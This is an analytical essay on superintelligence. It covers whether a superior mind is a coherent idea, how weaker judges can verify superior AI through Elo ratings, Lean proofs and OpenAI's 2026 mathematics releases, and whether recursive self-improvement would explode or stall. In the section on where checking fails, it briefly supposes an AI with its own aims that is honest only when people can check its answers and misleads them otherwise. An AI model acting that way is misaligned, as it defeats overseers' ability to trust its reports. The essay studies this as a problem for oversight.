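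Mathematics does at least take us beyond what we can picture. Nobody can visualise a ten-dimensional cube, but it is easy to prove that it has 1,024 corners. It is hard to investigate whether this ability has a limit because, as Wolpert recognises, anyone who writes about the inconceivable has to use human concepts. He considers some indirect ways to learn about it, including asking the AI systems that come after us. They might not be able to explain their answer, but they could tell us that we were missing something. Similarly, a child can reasonably believe that quantum theory exists without understanding it, since adults talk about it and use it to make things that work.

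If a superintelligence were as far beyond us as we are beyond a paramecium, we might live alongside it without suspecting it existed. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because people have the concept of a mind and can look for evidence of one. But even if it is accurate, it doesn't make superintelligence incoherent, since biologists exist although no paramecium could conceive of one.

### A talking lion and a machine without a self

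The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote, "If a lion could talk we would not understand him." Shanahan takes this to mean that understanding depends on a shared form of life, which includes biology, values and culture. A machine that was qualitatively superior to us might be harder to understand than the lion. Shanahan calls such a machine AI+, a term from Chalmers, but excludes any that engineers could produce just by making a human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous.

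Wittgenstein and Davidson seem to disagree about the lion. In Wittgenstein's example, the lion talks and we don't understand it. Davidson would say that if we could never understand any of the sounds it made, we would have no grounds to call them speech. But a zoologist can tell when a real lion is hungry or defending its cubs. An AI that has learned from human writing has no body like ours or a lion's, but it has absorbed much more of our culture than any lion has.

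Shanahan doubts that we have the concepts to understand every possible superior mind, but he describes one in some detail. His description starts from four conditions:

- A non-reflective creature, such as a human infant, can't tell how things seem from how they are.
- A pre-reflective creature can, so it is able to form hypotheses and test them.
- A reflective creature has noticed that everything it perceives might be an illusion, and gets caught up in puzzles about the self and the outside world.
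- A post-reflective creature has worked through those puzzles and no longer sees any deep division between itself and the world.

Shanahan thinks evolution has made the last condition almost unattainable for people, because our brains evolved to protect a single body. Software might reach it more easily. He adapts an example from the philosopher John Campbell, who imagined creatures that frequently split in two or merge, taking their memories with them. Shanahan adds quiet periods between these events so the creatures can finish a train of thought. Descartes's "I think" would mean little to them, and "there is thought" would suit them better. A post-reflective AI+ might also not want to build a successor, in which case an explosion would stop before it reached AI++. Shanahan admits that AI++ could come first, since the post-reflective condition isn't tied to any level of intelligence.

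Chalmers points out that these superior minds hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan himself prefers. He jokes that he could use the same method to predict that AI++ systems will be dualists. He thinks they are more likely to have kinds of philosophical insight that we haven't anticipated. That seems right, and it is a reason to distrust any detailed account of what a superior mind would believe. But Shanahan's creatures are about as unlike us as he could make them, and a reader can still follow what he says about them.

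### Noise from outside and nothing from inside

Hutter thinks the explosion itself might be unobservable. He imagines a society of software minds, the insiders, whose computers keep getting faster, while ordinary people, the outsiders, watch. In an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. At first the outsiders can record what happens and play it back in slow motion, but they soon fall behind. If the insiders lived a million times faster than we do, watching one day's recording slowed to our speed would take about 2,700 years. Later the recording equipment can't keep up either, and the outsiders can measure only crude physical properties such as heat. Hutter doubts they would still connect what they saw with intelligence.

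His main argument for this comes from data compression. The insiders have good reasons to compress their information, such as saving memory. A compression program removes regularities. In English the letter *u* nearly always follows *q*, so the program can leave out the *u* and restore it later. Each regularity it removes makes the remaining data harder to predict, and when none is left, the data look like a record of coin flips. A society that compressed everything perfectly would therefore look like random noise to anyone who tried to read its data.

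The point about compressed data is correct, but it applies only to the data. The bits of a compressed photograph look like noise, yet a computer can turn them back into a recognisable picture. Much of today's internet traffic looks almost random because people compress and encrypt it, but nobody concludes that the internet is a natural phenomenon, because we know who built it and can see what people do with it. Perfect compression is also impossible in general, because no program can always find the shortest description of an object.

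The insiders might not notice an explosion either. If their minds and their virtual surroundings all speed up by the same factor, their lives feel the same as before. If the extra computing power goes into creating more minds, the society as a whole may become more intelligent, but no individual does. Hutter asks whether an explosion has happened if neither the insiders nor the outsiders experience one.

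Chalmers is more inclined to think that both groups would notice. He expects even an inward explosion to have effects outside. In an outward explosion, the insiders turn more and more of the surrounding matter into computers. Hutter himself says this would threaten the outsiders, who might have to flee. Chalmers expects the outsiders either to interact briefly with the insiders or to die suddenly. He accepts that the outsiders probably wouldn't observe the whole process, but they wouldn't need to in order to have good evidence of an explosion.

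The insiders could probably detect a change in speed too, because not everything would speed up together. Hutter allows that they would see our world slow down if they had a window onto it. If they ran at a million times normal speed, they would see an ordinary clock outside tick once every eleven and a half days. Chalmers adds that better algorithms, unlike faster hardware, should produce differences in quality that the insiders could notice without a clock. For example, they might find that they could now solve a problem they had been stuck on for years. So an explosion could go unnoticed, as Hutter describes, but only if it were uniform, sealed off and based on speed alone.

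### Which kind of ignorance would make the idea incoherent?

The table shows what a weaker observer has in each of five cases.

| Case | Understands the thoughts? | Has evidence of thoughts? | Has evidence of superior results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward's child at the chess game | No, except in easy positions | Yes, the players talk to the child | Yes, one player resigns |
| Wittgenstein's talking lion | No | Yes for Wittgenstein, no for Davidson | No |
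| Pulses that nobody could ever translate | No | No, according to Davidson | Not from the pulses alone |
| A stupid machine that covers the planet with paperclip factories | There are none | No | Yes |
| Hutter's software society, once it is sealed off and too fast to record | No | Only from its early history | No |

Shanahan uses the paperclip machine to distinguish a super-intelligent system from a merely super-powerful one. A stupid system might turn the world into paperclips by releasing tiny self-replicating machines, so a vast effect on the world is not enough to show that a system has a mind. Success at many unfamiliar problems, especially ones that call for new ideas, would be better evidence.

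Our failure to understand a superintelligence's thoughts wouldn't show that superintelligence is incoherent. The phrase "forced checkmate in four moves" is meaningful even to the child who can't follow the player's thinking, because the child knows what checkmate is. To show that a superior *mind* makes no sense, a critic has to argue that we could never have any evidence of its thoughts. Davidson's argument would support that conclusion for something wholly untranslatable.

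Even that isn't enough to refute Good or Chalmers, because Good defines superintelligence by intellectual work and Chalmers measures it by behaviour. The critic also has to show that evidence of superior results is impossible in principle, not just hard to collect. If a machine designed drugs by a method nobody could follow and the patients recovered, we would have some evidence of its ability, whether or not we called what it did thinking.

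Finally, the critic must assume that a claim makes no sense if we could never have evidence for it. This assumption is doubtful. Because the universe is expanding, light that leaves some distant galaxies today will never reach us. We will never be able to check whether their stars are shining now, but it makes sense to say that they are.

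## Can superior ability be checked by a weaker judge?

Even if the idea of a superior mind makes sense, people might be unable to tell whether a particular machine has one. Several theorems limit what anybody can prove about programs, but they concern judging every possible program or reaching absolute certainty. They don't prevent a weaker judge from collecting good evidence about one machine. That evidence can be very strong in chess and mathematics, where an answer is often much easier to check than to find. It is weak when the results of advice take decades to appear.

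### Rice's theorem

No program can correctly tell, for every program, whether that program halts. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this limit to any property that depends only on which output a program gives for each input, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. One such property is always answering with an even number.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues concluded from Rice's theorem that nobody can decide in general whether a machine is intelligent. The physicist Matthew Fox disagrees in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Rice's theorem covers only "semantic" traits, which programs with the same outputs either all have or all lack, and Fox doubts that intelligence is one. He argues that people would think ChatGPT less intelligent if it gave the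 same answers but took a year over each. He is more confident that speed matters for superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have to beat people even at bullet chess, in which each player has a minute or two for the whole game. He admits that these are conjectures, since nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to prove them.

A time limit doesn't make a trait decidable, though Fox may be right that Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Suppose we could always tell whether a program stops within, say, a million times n² steps on every input of n symbols. For any program M, we could then write a second program that runs M for n steps, then stops if M is still running and loops for ever if M has finished. The second program meets the time limit exactly when M never halts, so we could solve the halting problem, which is impossible. There is probably no general test for intelligence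 across all possible programs and inputs, whether or not speed is part of the definition.

However, nobody needs such a test. As Fox points out, Rice's theorem doesn't prevent us from judging a particular program. If a program doubles whatever whole number it receives, anybody can see that its answers are always even. The theorem implies only that every method of judging programs will fail on some of them. Engineers can avoid this problem by writing programs that they know how to check. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires.

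Today's leading AI systems are much harder to check because developers train them instead of writing them line by line. Fox worries that future systems could be so opaque that they might as well have come from outer space. That is a serious problem, but it doesn't follow from Rice's theorem, and we can still test an opaque machine. For example, we can find out whether it can solve each of 500 particular problems within an hour by running it for at most 500 hours.

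### Powerful predictors

Legg proved a different limit in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A predictor sees a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and guesses each next digit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg asks how complex a predictor with unlimited time and memory must be to learn every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits.

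For every predictor p, there is a sequence that makes all its guesses wrong, because each digit is the opposite of what p expects. Suppose p first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The sequence 101010… defeats it every time. A program for such a sequence needs only a copy of p and an instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to n bits must therefore be about that complex itself:

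K(p) > n − c

Here c is a constant that doesn't depend on n or p. A short program can't be a very powerful predictor in this sense.

Legg then shows that beyond a certain level of complexity, nobody can prove that a predictor is this powerful. Given any consistent set of axioms, a program could search through all the proofs that follow from them until it finds one showing that some predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million bits, then print that predictor. The program has to contain the axioms, the search instructions and the number one million, which takes only about 20 bits to write, so it might be a thousand bits long. But the predictor it prints would have a complexity of about a million bits, which is impossible for the output of such a short program. So no such proof exists, even though predictors this powerful do. Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of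 axioms and machine, such proofs become impossible once the complexity of the sequences is of the order of 1,000 bits.

This limit would apply equally to a superintelligence that used the same axioms, so it has nothing to do with the judge's intelligence. It also relies on sequences that take so long to compute that nobody will ever see many of their digits. Legg proves that if some program can produce the nth digit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, apart from some early digits, then one short predictor can learn it. By the 300th digit, 2ⁿ is greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Only sequences that take at least that long to produce can require a complex predictor. The short predictor would be far too slow to use, though, so a practical one might still have to be complex.

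Legg concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Machine learning already works that way. We can't prove that a new weather model will always beat the old one, but we can check both models' forecasts against the actual weather for the next thousand days.

### Can a machine trust its successor?

The judge might be a machine deciding whether to build a more capable one. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes a difficulty for such machines. A machine that acts only on proofs can't fully trust a successor that uses the same proof system, even if the successor is just as careful.

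The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a consistent system of axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic. The theorem shows that S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true" only if S can prove P itself. Suppose P is "0 = 1". S can't prove P, because S is consistent, so it can't prove the conditional either. S therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

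Suppose machine A takes an action only if it can prove in S that the action is safe. It considers building B, which follows the same rule but thinks faster. A can't work out all of B's future actions in advance, since B is useful partly because it will think of things that A hasn't. A would like to argue as follows:

1. B will take an action only if S proves that the action is safe.
2. If S proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
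3. So all of B's actions will be safe.

By Löb's theorem, A can't prove step 2 in general, so it doesn't build B, even though B would apply the same standard as A.

A can avoid this problem by using a stronger system than B. We can add an axiom to S that says S's proofs are trustworthy. A machine that uses the new system, S+1, can approve a successor that uses S, and one that uses S+2 can approve a successor that uses S+1. But each machine then has to use a weaker system than its maker, so the line of trusted successors can't continue forever. A machine that starts with S+100 can have a line of 100, which would be enough for the 49 generations in Chalmers's example.

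Another approach uses probability instead of proof. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and gradually improves them. It learns to treat its own future probabilities as reliable. It is much too slow for practical use, and it doesn't cover how a machine should use those probabilities to decide which successor to build.

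The simplest solution is to stop demanding a proof. People trust their own future reasoning without one, and AI developers rely on tests. The Löbian obstacle doesn't prevent a machine from doing the same. But tests are less reassuring if a single bad choice could be disastrous. If each test has a 1% chance of approving a dangerous successor, the chance of at least one mistake in 49 generations is about 39%.

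### Checking and finding

To find the factors of 8,633, you could divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. The first 23 primes fail, but the 24th, 89, works, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. Someone given these factors can check them with one multiplication.

The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows quickly as the numbers get longer. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number, which took about 2,700 years of processor time. A laptop can multiply the two factors in less than a thousandth of a second, and a patient person who could never have found them can confirm by hand in a few days that they are right.

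If a machine plans a delivery route through 50 towns, we can add up the distances and see that its route is shorter than ours. It is much harder to confirm that no shorter route exists, but we don't need to confirm that to know that the machine is better than we are.

Most computer scientists believe that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their answers are easy to check, but nobody has proved it. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI claimed to have disproved a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve one such problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the disproof is correct, finding answers is easier than people thought, but it could still be much harder than checking them.

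A judge can even test an ability that they lack. If you are colour-blind, you can test a friend's claim that two balls which look identical to you are red and green. You hold the balls behind your back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them to your friend and ask whether you swapped them. Somebody who sees no difference has a 50% chance of being right each time, so their chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row is less than one in a million. If your friend gets all 20 right, you can be almost sure that they see a difference.

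Chess provides similar evidence. If you play a grandmaster, you can confidently predict that you will lose, but you can't predict the grandmaster's moves. If you could, you would be able to play equally well yourself. Chess organisations can also rank players who are much better than any of the officials. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points higher than the opponent's has an expected score of

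E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91%. After each game, the official raises or lowers the ratings according to whether the players did better or worse than expected. AlphaZero scored 57% in its 1,000-game match against Stockfish, which corresponds to a lead of about 52 points. Anyone who knows the results can do the calculation, however badly they play.

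### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Elo ratings can show that a machine plays better without explaining why. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn some of AlphaZero's ideas. They searched its neural network for patterns associated with particular plans. They kept only the patterns that they could teach to another AI system and that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games. They then used chess positions that illustrated each idea as puzzles.

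Four of the world's best players took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Gukesh Dommaraju, who won the title the following year. In the first of three phases, the players tried to solve puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. Each player studied three or four ideas, with four puzzles for each idea in every phase.

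| Grandmaster | Correct before the lesson | Correct after the lesson | Puzzles in all three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

Together, these percentages come to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 afterwards. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square from which a pawn can immediately chase it away. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the square it would retreat to, which seems to save time. But the pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. In one line of play, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better off, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't advanced. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move clever. The grandmaster had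 solved none of the four puzzles about this idea before the lesson, and solved two of four new ones afterward.

The experiment was small and had no control group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last phase. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's, and the players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another. One player failed to learn an idea about valuing space more than material. Schut and colleagues had selected ideas that looked teachable. The results suggest that the best human players can understand some AlphaZero ideas they would not have found alone, but there may be other ideas that nobody could teach them.

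### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof assistant is an extreme example of a weak judge. Lean, the best-known one, is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The checker follows fixed rules and could never discover an interesting theorem, but it can check a proof that took a brilliant mathematician ten years to find.

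On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI included Lean proofs of many results and warned that some of the others could contain errors. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release have not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

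Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. The cause was a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI discovered the problems in its own audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

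By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he worries that some of the results without Lean proofs may contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Even a valid Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, nobody had checked the paper's argument by computer.

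A computer can also verify a statement that isn't the one people care about. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, which is half of another famous open problem. A committee of physicists later released the Lean code, but *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a very critical blog post, objects that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The post quotes the official description of the problem, which excludes that form unless the proof also establishes further properties. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the same blogger notes that the committee's assessments, some of which are incomplete, mostly check that the Lean code agrees with the claims in ordinary language.

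People therefore still have to check that the Lean statement means what they think it means. This requires expertise, but it is usually much less work than checking the proof. The Yang–Mills manuscript is 1,147 pages long, and a judge who trusts Lean can find out whether the stated theorem is true without following all of it.

### Where checking fails

A chess game is over within hours, and Lean can check a proof soon after somebody has written it. But suppose a machine recommends a new pension system. Its full effects will take 40 years to appear, and nobody can run the same country twice to compare the results. We could test the machine on questions we can settle sooner, such as what inflation will be next year. This would be useful evidence, but skill at predicting next year's inflation may not carry over to the next 40 years. A machine with aims of its own could also keep a record that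 looks perfect by being honest whenever people can check its answers, and mislead them when they can't.

A second machine could help by looking for mistakes in the first one's work. A sign error may be hard to notice among hundreds of manuscripts, but it is easy to confirm once the second machine points it out. The pension system is harder to check, because two machines that disagree about how people will behave in 30 years may have no simple mistake to show the judge.

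Open-ended research is difficult to judge because a correct result may not be interesting. Lean can't check whether a theorem is important or whether anyone will be able to build on it. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, dismissed some of OpenAI's manuscripts as slop, while Michael Douglas of Harvard said their publication began a new era. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand a manuscript about one of his favourite problems. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, about one of the most prominent results, and its response described the result as a serious hallucination, according to 24 Канал's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). The result may still be correct, because the older model may have been too weak to judge it.

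It can also be hard to tell whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, replied that "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. Finding existing solutions is useful, but the announcement had claimed that GPT-5 produced new ones.

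Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, have a similar weakness, because they are only as reliable as their answer keys. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the key is wrong about ten. A machine that gets every question right will score 90. A weaker machine that makes some of the same mistakes as the examiners could score 95. If the examiners can't tell which of their answers are wrong, they will rank the two machines in the wrong order.

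Good average results can also hide a serious weakness. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that normally beats the best professionals. He exploited a weakness that thousands of ordinary games had not revealed, using a strategy that another program had discovered by searching for flaws.

A machine choosing among possible successors could compare their mathematics and programming much more reliably than their long-term judgement. The successors it chose would probably be better programmers, but their judgement might stay the same or get worse, and the machine might not notice.

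## Would self-improvement run out of returns?

A machine could surpass people at everything that matters and still not set off a capability explosion. Each discovery makes a self-improving machine a better researcher but leaves one fewer easy discovery to make. Progress speeds up if the machine improves faster than the remaining problems get harder, and otherwise slows down. Several critics expect it to slow down, and they are right that there will be obstacles. But nobody has measured the returns to AI research well enough to know whether those obstacles would prevent an explosion or only end one after it had begun.

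### A model with one number

Let C be the total amount of research that anyone has ever done on AI software. Let S be the quality of the software, meaning the number of artificial researchers that a fixed set of computers can run. The model assumes that

S = C^r

where r, the returns parameter, is the number of times S doubles when C doubles once. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software four times as efficient.

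Now suppose that AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good provides twice as many researchers, so C grows at the rate S:

dC/dt = S = C^r

To double S, the researchers have to multiply C by 2^(1/r). The time this takes is proportional to the amount of work, C, divided by its speed, C^r, which gives C^(1−r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. This factor is 0.89 for r = 1.2 and 1.35 for r = 0.7. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

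| r | Each doubling takes | Time for a thousandfold gain | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | 6.3 years | S becomes infinite after 9.2 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 10 years | S keeps doubling every year |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 54 years | The next doubling takes over 19 years |

Growth is explosive if r is above 1, exponential if r is exactly 1, and slower than exponential if r is below 1. For r = 1.2, the model reaches infinity at 9.2 years, which nothing real can do, so it must break down before then. The condition that r is at least 1 plays much the same role here as the proportionality thesis in Chalmers's argument.

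Ord points out that growth in S is a labour explosion, because it produces more researchers without making any of them more intelligent. He treats such models as a rough lower limit on what might happen, since the researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Do harder ideas prevent an explosion?

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow fast enough, for long enough, to leave us far behind. Growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold gain. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary and says they need correspondingly strong evidence. Fast growth in the past is not strong enough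 evidence, because fast growth often stops. In 1960 a model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s the figure was less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad adds that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so artificial researchers would face it too.

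Ideas do seem to get harder to find, but the returns model already allows for this. One extra unit of research improves S by a fraction r/C, which shrinks as C grows, whatever the value of r. Thorstad acknowledges that many people who predict an explosion build this effect into their models. He disagrees with them about how fast ideas get harder to find.

Thorstad's own example of chips suggests that improvements can get much harder to find without ruling out an explosion. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years. Since an 18-fold fall in research productivity didn't slow this growth, annual research effort must have risen about 18-fold, or just over four doublings. If total research grew at a similar rate, transistor counts doubled about five times for each doubling of research, so r was around 5. It would be lower if there had been little research before 1971, but still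 well above 1. This didn't cause an explosion because transistors don't design chips, and because chips need factories. The figures for drugs are much worse, but they are less relevant to self-improvement because drugs don't discover new drugs.

The evidence on AI software is thin. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which found that r could be above 1 but that the evidence was imperfect and varied between fields. That evidence can't rule out either the first or the last row of the table.

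The value of r could also fall over time. Bostrom suggested that the first emulation of a human brain would be easy to improve, because engineers could leave out unnecessary detail and make it run faster. Thorstad accepts that the first gains might be quick, and points out that Bostrom himself expects them to diminish soon afterwards. Suppose r is 1.2 for five doublings and then falls to 0.7. The software would become 32 times better in four years, and then progress would slow. Thorstad would be right that this wasn't a singularity, but a 32-fold increase in the number of AI researchers could still matter a great deal.

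### Linear science

Chollet thinks the history of science shows what happens to systems that improve themselves. Discoveries give scientists better tools. In *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) says the number of scientists also doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900, then grew tenfold every 50 years. Yet he sees only linear progress. He judges that physics advanced no further between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940.

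Chollet explains this with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random effort requirement, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, with 100 units of effort each, and choose the most valuable remaining discoveries they have enough effort to make. On average, the first researcher has an impact of 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet concludes that impact falls exponentially, and he applies this to an AI that improves itself. If each of its discoveries were worth 80% of the last, all of them together would be worth only five times the first. Its progress would slow toward zero unless its computing resources grew exponentially.

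But his figures don't fall exponentially. The second is 61% lower than the first, while the third is only 21% lower than the second. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, so two researchers achieve 1.39 times as much as one, and three achieve 1.69 times as much. These ratios are close to the square roots of 2 and 3, which are 1.41 and 1.73, so r is about ½ in the returns model. If an AI did its own research with r = ½, then C would grow as (t/2)² and S as t/2, so it would improve at a steady rate until the field had no discoveries left to make. It would neither stagnate, as Chollet predicts, nor explode. However, the ½ comes from the random numbers in his simulation, which he chose because he had no data. He also accepts that progress could be exponential at first if there were many big discoveries left to make.

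In his 2017 essay, Chollet went further and claimed that no complex system in the real world keeps growing by a constant factor, because some part of it always becomes a bottleneck. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky answers that the world economy has kept growing this way because people find ways round the bottlenecks. Chollet also argued that a brain with smarter parts would have more trouble coordinating them. Yudkowsky replies that the same argument would prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. He broadly agrees that scientific progress has recently been linear, but blames human institutions and brains. Every new scientist has to learn from scratch, whereas a machine can copy what another machine knows.

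The world economy is a counterexample to Chollet's general claim, but it grows by only a few per cent a year, much too slowly for an explosion. Ord describes the economist Michael Kremer's work on a better precedent, the long-run growth of the human population. Kremer found that over the last million years the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to its size. More people had more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. This feedback loop stopped when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. If better software leads directly to more artificial researchers, AI could start a similar loop, and it would run much faster because copying a program takes less time than raising a child.

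### Is progress in chess linear?

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. He cites research that found this in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and models of underground oil reservoirs. A blog post from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, makes the same argument about chess. The Elo ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computers and algorithms improved exponentially.

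Ord answers that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every ten years, we can say either that it improves by a fixed amount each decade or that it becomes ten times stronger each decade. Ord doubts there is a fact about which description is right.

This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it isn't evidence for an explosion. Thorstad fairly challenges anyone who says that computers have become exponentially more intelligent to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become that much more intelligent.

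One candidate measure is the research organisation METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. It has grown exponentially in recent years. Ord warns that it resembles an engineer's measure of the average time between failures. A system that never failed at METR's office tasks would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly. The S in the returns model avoids part of this problem, because the number of researchers a computer can run is a natural quantity to count.

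### A million researchers and the same computers

AI researchers need computers as well as ideas, so a shortage of computing power could stop an explosion even if r is above 1. More generally, Thorstad notes that if we can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as we like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.

Whitfill and Wu ask whether researchers and computing power are complements or substitutes. Taxis and taxi drivers are complements, because extra drivers are useless without extra taxis. Buses and trains are substitutes, because a city with more trains can manage with fewer buses. Researchers might be able to substitute for computing power by choosing their experiments more carefully or trying out ideas on small models. Whitfill and Wu describe research effort with a standard formula from economics:

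F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- K is the computing power available for experiments.
- L is the amount of labour, human or artificial.
- γ is the weight of computing power, between 0 and 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

Suppose K and L both start at 1, γ is ½, and AI then multiplies labour (L) by a million while the computers (K) stay the same.

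| σ | Research effort afterwards |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 250,000 times as much |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much |
| ½ | Twice as much |

If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as r is also above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a fixed ceiling. An explosion could still happen, but only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. In that case, human researchers could cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

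They estimated σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in that period, so firms that could easily substitute one for the other should have bought much more of it. Their first version of the model gives σ = 2.58, which would make the two strong substitutes. At that value, if wages doubled relative to the price of computing, a firm would use about six times as much computing power per researcher.

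The second version assumes that researchers need experiments almost as large as the training runs of the best models, so experiments become more expensive as the models grow. It gives σ = −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each for one firm in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess many of the wages. They also assumed that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the second estimate, because it means the number of large experiments a firm could run never changed. Whitfill and Wu admit that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

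How much a shortage of computing power would limit self-improvement depends heavily on how well researchers can learn from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full one, the same computers can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu assume this advantage stays fixed. If artificial researchers kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, the shortage would matter less and less.

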